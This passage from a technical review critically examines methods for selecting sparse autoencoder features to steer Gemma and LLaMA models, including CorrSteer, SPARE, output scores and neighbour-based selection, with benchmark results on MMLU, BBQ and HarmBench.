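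Cho and colleagues point out that many of these features are inactive on correct answers and that SAE activations cannot be negative. Subtracting an inactive feature's direction therefore moves the residual stream to a point that has no meaning in terms of the SAE's features. Their result is evidence against subtracting a fixed amount every time, but it doesn't show whether subtraction with a limit, as in SPARE, would help.

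Cho and colleagues ran two further controls to test whether the labels matter. When they shuffled the labels before selecting features, MMLU accuracy fell to 6.24%. When they instead chose the same number of features per layer at random, it fell to 6.29%. The model was mostly writing tokens other than answer letters, so they repeated both tests while forcing it to choose among A, B, C and D. Accuracy was then 28.63% and 28.66%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

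They conclude that the improvement comes from the selected features and not from steering itself. But the unsteered model scores 55.39% when forced to choose a letter, so the random features cut its accuracy almost in half. The control shows that steering the model in arbitrary directions harms its performance. A neutral comparison would use random vectors that leave the model's abilities intact and measure how much better the correlated features do.

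Some details of the controls are also puzzling. Few features fire on any one token, so the coefficient rule should give most random features a coefficient near zero and leave the model almost unchanged. Since the random features did damage the model, they must have received larger coefficients in some other way or come from a more active group. With shuffled labels, Cho and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.038 at layer 1 and nothing above the threshold at other layers. But with 4,000 answers, the best of several thousand features should reach a correlation of around 0.05 by chance, and the formal definition of CorrSteer contains no threshold other than zero. It is also hard to see why one weakly correlated feature at layer 1 would do as much damage as a random feature at every layer.

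### Whether correlation beats other rankings

Cho and colleagues compared CorrSteer with mutual information, Fisher information and contrastive activation addition. Over five runs on MMLU, CorrSteer-A averaged 55.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.59. Mutual information averaged 54.97% (0.87) and the contrastive method 55.13% (1.00). If we treat the runs as independent, CorrSteer-A's leads of 0.51 and 0.35 points are about 1.1 and 0.7 times their standard errors. Five runs are too few to show which of these three methods is more accurate on this benchmark.

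On ambiguous BBQ, mutual information did better than CorrSteer-A. It turned 1,099 wrong answers into right ones and 5 right answers into wrong ones, while CorrSteer-A averaged 801 and 70. On HarmBench, CorrSteer-A did clearly better than the other methods, although only 108 prompts were available for selecting the features. It gained 70 refusals and lost 16 on average, while mutual information gained 22 and lost 53, and the contrastive method gained none and lost 132.

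The comparison is more informative about ranking rules than about complete methods. Cho and colleagues label the mutual information baseline "SPARE" but describe it as positive-only, which means it lacks SPARE's capped subtraction. SPARE did badly with additions alone in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, so the baseline may understate what the original method can do.

In their conference slides, Cho and colleagues report that all three rival methods improved when adapted to use generation-time activations. If so, part of CorrSteer's success comes from reading activations during generation, which can also help other ranking rules. The ablation with prompt tokens supports this. On MMLU, the choice of tokens changed the score by 3.4 points, several times the gap between correlation and mutual information.

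### Knowledge or answer format

MMLU answers must be a valid letter, and Gemma-2 2B often writes something else. Cho and colleagues say that steering largely solves this problem, so some of the accuracy gain may come from format. The most direct evidence comes from constrained decoding, which here restricts the unsteered model to the four letters. On one seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), this restriction alone raised accuracy from 52.23% to 55.39%. CorrSteer-A, without the restriction, reached 56.32%. Forcing a valid letter therefore accounts for 3.16 points of CorrSteer-A's 4.09-point gain.

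Even the remaining 0.93 points may be partly due to the choice of seed. In the MMLU runs, the seed changes only which questions CorrSteer uses to select features. The test questions and the unsteered model stay the same, so the figure of 55.39% should hardly vary. CorrSteer-A averages 55.48% over five seeds, only 0.09 points higher.

Cho and colleagues reach a different conclusion from another experiment, which they sum up on their project page as "Knowledge, Not Formatting". They sorted the 25 selected MMLU features by their descriptions, removed the 11 about structure (such as semicolons, colons and code), and steered with the 14 they considered semantic, such as medical and mathematical ones. Accuracy averaged 55.12%, which preserves 89% of the average gain.

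The experiment doesn't support that summary. The semantic features reached 55.12%, slightly less than the unsteered model scores when forced to pick a letter. The categories also depend on automatic descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, which generally summarise the text a feature fires on. A feature that fires on medical text may still push the model towards replying with a single letter. To separate the two explanations, one would have to restrict both the steered and the unsteered model to valid letters.

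Another ablation makes the format explanation more plausible. CorrSteer-S alone scored 52.82% on MMLU in an early version of the paper. When the researchers also added the SAE's decoder constant, b_dec, in a single-layer version of the method, the score rose to 55.38%. This constant is the same for every input and carries no information about chemistry or law. Cho and colleagues suggest that it strengthens adherence to the answer format by increasing the size of the residual stream.

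In their main results on MMLU-Pro, Cho and colleagues restricted both the steered and unsteered models to valid options. With steering, accuracy rose from 30.30% to an average of 30.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.19 over five runs. Invalid answers cannot explain this small gain. The restriction itself raised the unsteered model's score much more, from 14.00% to 30.30%.

Gemma's score on SimpleQA, which has no answer options, barely changed, rising from 3.63% to 3.80%. The early version of the paper took this to confirm that steering improves adherence to the task without adding factual knowledge. That interpretation fits the MMLU evidence better than the later slogan does. Semantic features may still matter on other tasks. On ambiguous BBQ, steering with the 14 semantic features scored 63.93%, compared with 62.06% for the full set, so the structural features lowered the score slightly.

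### Whether the feature causes the answer or records it

A feature that correlates with an outcome may be a consequence of it rather than a cause. When a model refuses a HarmBench request, any feature that responds to the wording of refusals will be active. Such a feature correlates with refusal because the model has already begun to refuse. Max-pooling makes this more likely, because one strong activation late in the answer is enough to give the feature a high value. One-letter answers avoid the problem because CorrSteer reads the activations before the letter is generated.

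The features selected for HarmBench in Gemma-2 2B fit this explanation. Their descriptions include forms of the verb "to be" at layer 4 (r = 0.70), declarations of identity at layer 5 (r = 0.74) and first-person pronouns at layer 24 (r = 0.70). One would expect all three in sentences where a model says it is an AI and cannot help. The top feature at layer 1 has a correlation of 0.69, although it responds to semicolons, which have no obvious connection with recognising a harmful request.

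The correlations on HarmBench also follow a different pattern from those on MMLU. On MMLU, the correlation of the best feature in a layer rises from 0.14 at layer 1 to about 0.40 at layer 19, which makes sense if the model works out its answer gradually. On HarmBench, it is already 0.69 at layer 1 and stays between 0.69 and 0.78 at every later layer. The first layers have done little processing beyond the tokens themselves, so a correlation that high suggests that the label can be predicted from the words of the answer.

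Cho and colleagues reply that they use correlation only to propose candidates, then intervene on the residual stream to test whether amplifying those candidates changes the outcome. Setting the activation directly rules out a hidden common cause, which could mislead someone who only observed the correlation. A feature that correlates with success but doesn't improve results when steered is either a by-product or in conflict with other features, and CorrSteer-P is designed to remove it.

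Adding the whole set of HarmBench vectors caused the refusal rate to rise from 44.64% to 67.50%. This result does not show that every feature in the set contributes, or that the model has become better at recognising harm.

A feature that tracks the wording of refusals could also cause refusals. If steering makes "I am not" a more likely opening, the model may continue from there to a refusal. In an example on the project page, steered LLaMA gave this kind of answer when asked how to steal enriched uranium, saying that it didn't know and was not a nuclear physicist. The features selected for LLaMA on HarmBench also include one for first-person pronouns.

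*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) states the objection in general terms and names CorrSteer among the methods it applies to. Correlations describe the activations that arise on ordinary prompts, but steering can move the residual stream in directions that don't occur on those prompts. Two models could behave identically on every observed activation and still respond differently to the same steering. In the paper's simplest example, two quantities always rise and fall together, so both correlate perfectly with the output, but adding to the first does nothing because only the second affects the output.

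They propose estimating the effect of an intervention directly:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

H is the model's activation, Δ(H) is the planned change to it, and F is the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient ∇F measures how sensitive F is to each part of the activation, and E is an average over prompts. The calculation needs one backward pass per prompt, which CorrSteer avoids.

Guo and colleagues tested this estimate at one layer in each of four models, including Gemma-2 2B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, on short tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. They switched off single features and checked whether the answer became more or less likely. When this had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction in 91% to 97% of cases. A prediction based on how the feature's activation varied with the output was right in 17% to 35%. This figure is low partly because the prediction used only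 the final position, so features that fire elsewhere got a prediction of zero, which counted as wrong.

They also used each method to select sets of up to ten features. In every combination of model and task, switching off the set chosen by gradient changed the answer's probability more than switching off the set chosen by correlation. They planned this comparison after seeing their overall results, and it measures the size of the change in either direction, not whether adding the features makes answers more accurate. The gradient is a local estimate, and for most features it was badly wrong when they steered at five times the feature's highest observed activation.

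Guo and colleagues still consider correlation useful for finding candidate features, as long as claims about an intervention are supported by evidence about that intervention. Cho and colleagues defend their method similarly, but only one of their three variants, CorrSteer-P, tests features by intervention before selecting them. CorrSteer-S and CorrSteer-A use correlation alone.

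## Why a highly ranked feature may steer poorly

Most of the rankings described so far score a feature by its activation, but steering adds the feature's decoder direction. A feature that detects a topic does not necessarily make the model write about it.

### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes two roles a feature can have. Input features mainly detect patterns in the text the model reads, while output features mainly raise the probability of particular tokens in the text it writes. A feature can have either role, both or neither, so the paper scores each role separately.

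Both scores use a list of tokens that the feature should promote. To get this list, Arad and colleagues apply the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction. The logit lens treats a vector from inside the model as if it were the final residual stream and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the list, ℓ. For an early layer, the logit lens skips most of the network, so the list is only a guess about what the direction will do.

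For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences on which the feature activates strongly and note the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of T that also appears in the list:

S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

The output score requires an intervention. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the highest activation that any feature has on that prompt. They then compare the next-token probabilities with those of the unsteered model:

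P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Here p is the probability of the most likely token from ℓ, r is that token's rank in the vocabulary, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 250,000 tokens, and amplifying the feature moves its best token from rank 100 and probability 0.001 to rank 1 and probability 0.6. The output score is then about 0.6. The rank term makes little difference, since it multiplies the probability by 0.996 even for a token ranked 1,000th. In practice, the score measures how much more likely the model is to write one of the 20 tokens next when the feature is amplified.

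Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both measures, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

One feature at layer 8 of the 2B model fires on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength had no clear effect on the text, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its token list is forms of "hair". When steered with this feature at a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

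Features with high scores on both measures can also steer poorly. The top token for one such feature is "contact", but steering with it made the model write "lenses" over and over, which someone who chose the feature from its activations would not have expected. The added direction seems to have acted like the word "contact" in the prompt, and the model supplied the word that often follows it.

### What filtering by output score gains

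Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts useful steering by generating 50 short texts with each feature and counting how often tokens from its list appeared. Without a filter, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size did not improve it significantly. A much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4.

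Part of the gain comes from removing early layers. Using only features from roughly the last 40% of each model's layers raised the average to about 0.8 without any scoring. The test is also partly circular because it counts the same 20 tokens that the output score uses. It shows that a feature which promotes its tokens after one prompt usually promotes them after others.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, provides a more independent test. A language model judges whether the steered text contains a given concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, with each judgement on a scale from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Arad and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B and 1,000 pairs of a concept and a feature, with these results:

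| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, but that compares its filtered scores with the SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. The paper's own unfiltered run already scored well above those figures, possibly because it sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. Compared with that run, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

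Each concept in this test comes with one assigned feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept. The filtered averages therefore cover only the concepts that were easier to steer, while the published scores of other methods cover all of them. Researchers can use the output score to identify features that will probably fail, but it does not give them a better feature for the same concept.

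### Interpretable features and useful features

Many researchers choose features by reading their descriptions, which assumes that a feature with a clear meaning will also steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-2.5 3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, using one middle layer per model.

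Wang and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model read 15 snippets on which a feature fired and write a description of the feature. The model then used the description to predict whether the feature would fire on each of 14 other snippets, and the score was the share of correct predictions. They measured steering with the AxBench procedure, using 100 features per SAE. They tried six strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five other instructions.

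Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.298 between the SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Across all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54, and disappeared among those with many active features.

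This figure describes whole SAEs, so a researcher can't use it to choose a feature within one. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues steered with only the most interpretable 10% of features. The average steering score fell by 35% in Gemma-2 2B and 19% in Gemma-2 9B, and rose by 10% in Qwen-2.5 3B.

A feature's interpretability score can be a poor guide to how well it steers. A feature in Gemma-2 2B for the symbol "pi" in mathematical expressions had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of zero. Another feature, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", scored 0.57 for interpretability and 1.32 for steering. Steering with it produced text about The Body Shop planning to open a branch.

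The second example also suggests a weakness in the measurement. The steering judge checks the text against the feature's description, and almost any sentence contains words related to actions. A vague description can therefore make a feature look good at steering, and an inaccurate one can make an effective feature look useless. The interpretability score of 0.57 is also lower than a judge could get by always predicting "off". Ten of the 14 test snippets are random, so if the feature stays off in all ten, that judge would score 0.71. The weak relationship between interpretability and steering may partly reflect poor descriptions.

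SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately steered slightly worse (tau of about −0.2 on two measures of reconstruction). They were also less interpretable (tau of about −0.4). Sparsity probably explains much of this, because an SAE with fewer active features loses more of the original activation but tends to have more interpretable features.

### Selecting by change in confidence

Wang and colleagues also propose a replacement for the output score, called Δ Token Confidence. It measures how much a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token, whatever that token is. If p₁ to p_k are the k highest next-token probabilities, then:

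C_k = −(1/k) Σ log pᵢ

ΔC_k = C_k(steered) − C_k(unsteered)

A lower C_k means a more confident model. Wang and colleagues use k = 1, which worked best of the four values they tried, so C depends only on the highest token probability. If steering raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, C falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. If steering instead lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05, the change is +1.39. Wang and colleagues treat large changes in either direction as promising, and they measure them after a neutral phrase much like the one in the output score.

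The table gives the average steering score for each model on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ Token Confidence | Gain over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

The paper claims an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, which is more than any row of the table supports. That figure is the difference between two percentage gains, averaged over three models. In Gemma-2 2B, for example, Δ Token Confidence gave a 146.28% gain over no selection and the output score gave a 74.87% gain, a difference of 71.41 percentage points. Measured directly against the output score, the average gain is about 30%.

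The selection procedure may inflate even this gain. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several subsets of high-scoring features, some with only one to five features in each direction, then steered with each subset and kept the one that worked best. Some of that subset's lead will be luck, so its result overstates how well it steers. For comparison, they used a subset of the same size chosen by output score, but a different size might have worked better for features chosen that way.

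The improvement was statistically significant across the 90 SAEs, averaging 0.079 on the two-point scale (confidence interval 0.026 to 0.131). But the output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. With the Gated SAEs on Gemma-2 9B, for example, it scored 0.389, compared with 0.143 for Δ Token Confidence.

After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell almost to zero (tau = 0.08, with a confidence interval that includes zero). In the October preprint of the same study, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported a tau of −0.07, but there they compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection instead of the final score. Neither figure supports the stronger suggestion, made in both versions, that interpretability may be harmful among the best steering features.

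Δ Token Confidence identifies features with a strong effect, whether or not they promote anything related to their supposed meaning. A feature that makes the model certain of an irrelevant word scores as high as one that makes it certain of the right word. The AxBench judge therefore has to determine whether the effect is the intended one.

### Neighbouring features and feature splitting

The output score and Δ Token Confidence test one feature at a time, but many methods steer with a hundred or more. Liu and colleagues examined how the quality of a feature set depends on its size. They used four ranking rules: difference in means, the firing-frequency rule from *SAIF*, the combination of these two used in Steering Target Atoms, and SPARE's mutual information. The tasks were resolving conflicts between a passage and the model's memory, changing the sentiment of a text, and avoiding toxic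 language.

As the set grew from 100 to 1,500 features, the success rate generally rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell, and it did not keep improving under any ranking rule. In a separate test of detoxification on Gemma-2 2B, using ten times as many features lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 3.3 points, depending on the rule. Adding lower-ranked features indiscriminately therefore does some harm.

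Liu and colleagues tested the order within the list with the random swaps mentioned at the start of this report. They kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets beat the original top 100. About half of the features drawn would already have been in the top 100, so a typical mixed set shared around three-quarters of its features with the original. With 32 attempts, a few sets could also have won by chance. The experiment shows that better sets exist near the top of the ranking, but it provides little evidence about whether the first 50 features are in the right order.

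Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE represents one broad concept as several narrower features. For example, an SAE might have separate features for insults, swearing and angry complaints instead of one for hostile language. Steering with each of these features could have similar effects, but their statistical scores could be very different because some fire more often or more strongly on the examples used for ranking. A top-k rule would then keep some of these features and miss others.

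Liu and colleagues looked for such fragments by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates positive from negative examples by a single direction in the activations. Features near the top of each ranking tended to point in a similar direction to the probe, and the similarity fell quickly further down the list. Some low-ranked features were still close to the probe's direction, and Liu and colleagues regard these as useful features that the ranking missed.

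Similarity to a probe is weak evidence that a feature will steer well. In their own experiments, steering Gemma-2 2B with the probe's direction itself raised success on the knowledge conflicts only from 41.1% to 42.4%, while the feature-based methods reached between 58% and 60%. The probe did much better on Llama-2 7B, raising success from 38.1% to 65.4%. A direction that separates two groups of examples well can still be poor at changing the output, as Arad and colleagues also found for single features.

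Their repair, Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection, works with any of the four rankings:

1. Choose a set size k and a larger pool of top-ranked candidates.
2. Take the highest-ranked feature as a core feature.
3. Add the features in the pool whose decoder directions are most similar to it.
4. Move down the ranking and repeat until the set contains k features.
5. Multiply each neighbour's coefficient by its highest cosine similarity to any core feature.

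With k = 100 and four neighbours per core feature, the set would contain about 20 core features and 80 neighbours if no neighbours overlapped. A neighbour with a normal coefficient of 5 and a similarity of 0.4 would get a coefficient of 2.

Over five seeds, the repair raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of two models, four ranking rules and three tasks. The gains ranged from 0.02 to 4.5 points, with a median of about 1.2. Half were between one and about two points, and 17 were significant at the lenient level of 0.1. On Gemma 3 12B, success rose in 11 of 12 combinations, by at most 2.75 points. Fluency hardly changed.

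The consistent gains from adding neighbours suggest that the effect is real, but the choice of ranking rule often matters more. On the sentiment task with Llama-2 7B, scores under the original rules ranged from 45.1% to 65.6%, while adding neighbours raised them by 1.3 to 3.0 points.

The best evidence that similarity matters comes from replacing the neighbours with random features from the same pool. In the detoxification test on Gemma-2 2B, sets with true neighbours did 2.0 to 6.1 points better than sets with random ones. The random replacements also did worse than the original top-ranked features, so the rankings do contain useful information. The ablation results for the reweighting step are harder to use, because the baseline figures are labelled as Gemma-2 detoxification but are identical to the Llama-2 figures for knowledge conflicts in the main results.

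The examples of neighbours also fit the feature-splitting explanation only partly. As it predicts, a feature for frustration and anger had two neighbours for profanity and strong negative emotion, with cosine similarities of about 0.2. But a feature for differing values in relationships had a much closer neighbour, at 0.44, whose description refers to programming errors. Some of these descriptions may be wrong, but if they are right, two features can point in similar directions without being parts of one concept, and adding the neighbour adds an unrelated concept.

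### Predicting the necessary push

Neighbours may also help to predict how strongly a feature must be amplified before it has an effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, studied this for refusal. They define the required push as the smallest coefficient that raises the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts:

α* = min{α : B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

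Here B is the share of prompts refused. The experiment used eight positive coefficients from 0.25 to 20 and two predictors. The first was a feature's highest cosine similarity to any other decoder direction. The second was its average similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours, which the paper calls neighbour density. A researcher can compute both from the SAE's weights without running the language model.

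A feature whose decoder direction is similar to those of other features might be expected to need less steering strength. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of one also moves the residual stream 2 units along the other. If both features promote refusal, their effects add up.

The results agreed with this to varying degrees. They were measured with Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation, and a negative value means that features in denser neighbourhoods needed smaller coefficients. The strongest correlation was −0.546, for 73 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B. In the 2B model, ρ was −0.288 at layer 20 and −0.512 at layer 22, but the relationship disappeared at layer 24. In LLaMA-3.1 8B, ρ was about −0.2 at both layers tested.

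These correlations apply only to the order of the features. When Khan and colleagues tried to predict the coefficient itself, their model explained almost none of the variance, partly because the grid of coefficients was coarse. At layer 20 of the 2B model, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5, which left little variation to predict. Someone using these measures could decide which features to try first, but would still have to search for the right coefficient.

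The refusal measurements were also poor. A keyword classifier found only 57.5% of refusals and missed many of the softer ones. Khan and colleagues argue that this probably weakened the measured correlations, which follows if the errors are random. But if some features tend to produce soft refusals and others blunt ones, the classifier would make the first group look less effective at steering, and this could raise or lower the correlation.

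A feature that needs little force to steer may still steer poorly. Khan and colleagues' explanation is that a feature in a dense neighbourhood is easy to steer because the push also moves the residual stream along other features. Some of those features may be unrelated to refusal, and the study did not measure side effects.

### What a score can tell before any task is run

A statistical ranking measures how closely a feature's activity tracks a behaviour, and an intervention score measures how much the feature changes the model's output, so it makes sense to use them together. Khan and colleagues used both to choose their candidates. They first ranked features by how much more often each fired on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept the top 300. They then removed those whose decoder directions barely changed the output. Only 75 of the 300 passed this minimal test at layer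 20 of Gemma-2 9B. All 300 passed in LLaMA-3.1 8B, so the filter did not help to choose among them.

This kind of screening takes little compute, since the output score needs one forward pass per feature and no examples of the task. It can identify features that do almost nothing when amplified, but it can't show whether a change in the output is an improvement. A feature that strongly promotes the letter "B" would have an excellent output score, but on a four-option multiple-choice test with evenly distributed answers, it would push the model towards the wrong option on three questions out of four. A feature that promotes "Sorry" would also score well, whether the request was dangerous or harmless.

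The output score is also limited because it is measured by steering very strongly after one neutral phrase, whereas CorrSteer sets each coefficient to a typical activation. A feature that dominates the next token at ten times the normal scale may have no visible effect at the strength a researcher would use.

The scores also leave out interactions between features, which Arad and colleagues name as an open problem. Nearly half of the layers that CorrSteer-A steers in Gemma-2 2B are early layers, where output scores are usually close to zero, so a filter based on that score would probably reject many of their features. Some of these features might still be useful, because a vector added early can change the answer through later layers without promoting any of the tokens on its own list. The output score would not measure this effect, so a researcher would have to steer the model on the task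 to find it.

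## Steering one layer compared with steering several

CorrSteer-S steers with one feature at one layer, while CorrSteer-A steers with one feature at every layer except the first. Cho and colleagues ran both variants on the same benchmarks, and the table gives the percentage correct. For Gemma-2 2B, ± gives the standard deviation over five runs, or three for GSM8K. The LLaMA-3.1 8B results have no standard deviations and do not include GSM8K.

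| Benchmark | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, S | Gemma, A | LLaMA, unsteered | LLaMA, S | LLaMA, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.21 ± 0.04 | 52.99 ± 0.47 | 55.48 ± 0.59 | 61.41 | 61.51 | 61.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.40 ± 0.21 | 30.38 ± 0.08 | 30.93 ± 0.19 | 32.13 | 32.55 | 34.71 |
| SimpleQA | 3.78 ± 0.17 | 3.68 ± 0.07 | 3.74 ± 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.46 ± 0.21 | 62.39 ± 0.02 | 62.06 ± 0.84 | 83.97 | 83.98 | 86.83 |
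| BBQ, disambiguated | 75.38 ± 0.14 | 75.70 ± 0.01 | 76.53 ± 0.23 | 90.07 | 90.13 | 90.30 |
| HarmBench | 46.61 ± 2.78 | 46.61 ± 0.76 | 73.75 ± 8.84 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 17.86 |
| XSTest | 86.35 ± 0.32 | 86.77 ± 0.48 | 86.98 ± 1.45 | 61.27 | 62.22 | 58.41 |
| GSM8K | 54.44 ± 0.35 | 53.63 ± 0.72 | 40.34 ± 24.43 | – | – | – |

On Gemma, CorrSteer-A has the higher average on six of the eight benchmarks, although the count in the paper's text is five. Its leads on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, disambiguated BBQ and HarmBench are large compared with the variation between runs, each at least six times its standard error. Its leads on SimpleQA and XSTest, and CorrSteer-S's lead on ambiguous BBQ, are too small to mean much.

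On LLaMA, CorrSteer-A is ahead on five of seven benchmarks. Several of the gaps are a fraction of a point, and without spreads we can't tell which would appear again in another run. HarmBench is the clear exception. Of 280 harmful requests, the model refused 2 without steering, 1 with CorrSteer-S and 50 with CorrSteer-A.

The GSM8K result shows the risk of steering at every layer. Three runs scoring about 54%, 54% and 12% would produce the reported mean and standard deviation, so CorrSteer-A may have left the model's arithmetic intact in two runs and severely impaired it in the third. Cho and colleagues attribute the instability to the task, since different steps of a solution may need different steering. However, CorrSteer-S also applies one fixed direction to every step, and it reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point.

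### Why the comparison does not isolate the number of layers

Cho and colleagues conclude that combining features across layers produces gains that a single feature cannot. But CorrSteer-A also uses 25 times as many features on Gemma and changes the residual stream much more. Either difference could explain the gains.

The published feature lists include the coefficients needed to estimate how far steering moves the residual stream. Gemma's decoder directions have length 1, so each coefficient equals the distance moved at that layer. The next table compares the coefficient of the most correlated feature, which CorrSteer-S would use, with the sum of all 25 coefficients in CorrSteer-A. The lists show one set of features per task, while the gains are averages over several runs that may have selected different features.

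| Benchmark | Layer of top feature | Its coefficient | Sum of 25 coefficients | Ratio | Gain from S | Gain from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19 | 8.4 | 199 | 24 | +0.78 | +3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 11.4 | 126 | 11 | −0.02 | +0.53 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 17 | 6.8 | 199 | 29 | +2.93 | +2.60 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 17 | 8.5 | 230 | 27 | +0.32 | +1.15 |
| HarmBench | 7 | 5.0 | 495 | 98 | 0.00 | +27.14 |
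| GSM8K | 24 | 10.2 | 239 | 23 | −0.81 | −14.10 |

HarmBench has the largest ratio and the largest gain. Its most correlated feature (r = 0.78) is in layer 7 and activates on legal language about rejecting arguments in court. CorrSteer-S adds 5.0 units of this feature and leaves the average refusal rate unchanged. CorrSteer-A adds the same 5.0 units and 24 other features, including 61.6 units at layer 23, 50.3 at layer 24 and 57.4 at layer 25.

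The total push is the sum, 495, if all 25 directions are the same and every layer passes earlier pushes on unchanged. If the directions are at right angles to each other, the combined push is the square root of the sum of squares, which is 131, still 26 times the push from CorrSteer-S. Both ratios may exaggerate the difference, because the residual stream is usually longer at late layers, so 60 units at layer 23 may disturb it no more than a much smaller push at layer 7. Dividing each push by the typical length of the stream at that layer would give a fair comparison.

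Another possible explanation for the HarmBench gap is that the feature at layer 25, described as "negative sentiments or refusals", raises the refusal rate by itself. Features that directly promote tokens are concentrated in the last third of the model, as explained in the previous section. CorrSteer-S never uses the layer 25 feature because its correlation, 0.71, is slightly lower than that of the feature at layer 7.

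A larger push does not always help. On ambiguous BBQ, steering one feature at layer 17 did as well as steering 25 features with 29 times the total push. But the size of the push clearly matters on HarmBench. In one experiment on Gemma, Cho and colleagues kept the same features and scaled all the coefficients by a common factor. The refusal rate rose from 46.4% without steering to 54.64% at half strength and 60.36% at full strength, then fell to 7.50% at double strength.

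Three controls would help to separate the explanations:

- **Equal total push.** The experimenter could increase the coefficient at one layer until its push matches that of CorrSteer-A, relative to the length of the stream. A push that large might wreck the text, so it would also be useful to shrink CorrSteer-A's coefficients to match CorrSteer-S. The half-strength run above doesn't come close, because its summed push is still about 49 times that of CorrSteer-S.
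- **Equally many features.** The 25 most correlated features of a single layer could be compared with one feature from each of 25 layers.
- **A single layer chosen by validation.** CorrSteer-S picks its layer by correlation, which may be the wrong criterion. CorrSteer-P already steers with each layer's feature alone on held-out questions, so the pipeline already produces the scores needed to find the best single feature.

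### How pushes at successive layers compound

A push at one layer is still present in the residual stream when the next push arrives. If δ_l is the accumulated change to the stream on reaching layer l, and c_l d_l is the push added there, then for small changes:

δ_{l+1} ≈ (I + G_l)(δ_l + c_l d_l)

I is the identity matrix, which carries the change forward unaltered. G_l describes how the layer's own output responds to the change, and this response can strengthen, weaken or redirect the change.

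Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 5 at each of three successive layers. If the layers pass earlier additions on unchanged, the total has length 15 when the three vectors point in the same direction and about 8.7 when they are at right angles to each other. If the vectors point in the same direction and each layer amplifies what it receives by 10%, the total just after the third addition is 5 × 1.21 + 5 × 1.1 + 5, or about 16.6, because the first vector has been amplified twice and the second once.

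Compounding is a particular problem for CorrSteer-A because its coefficients come from runs without steering. If a feature at layer 20 typically activates at 10 on correct answers, CorrSteer-A adds 10 units of it. But if steering at layers 1 to 19 has already raised the feature to 7, it ends up at about 17. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that layers may amplify features redundantly, and suggest that future work could make the selected directions more nearly orthogonal.

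The clearest example of harmful compounding involves the SAE's decoder constant, b_dec. Even at one layer, adding it helped Gemma on only two of four tests. It raised the score on MMLU to 55.38% and on disambiguated BBQ from 75.42% to 77.00%, but lowered it on ambiguous BBQ from 59.10% to 54.00% and on MMLU-Pro from 30.30% to 29.79%. The disambiguated BBQ score is slightly above the 76.53% from CorrSteer-A, which steers at every layer, so steering one layer can match steering every layer on at least one benchmark if the added vector is different.

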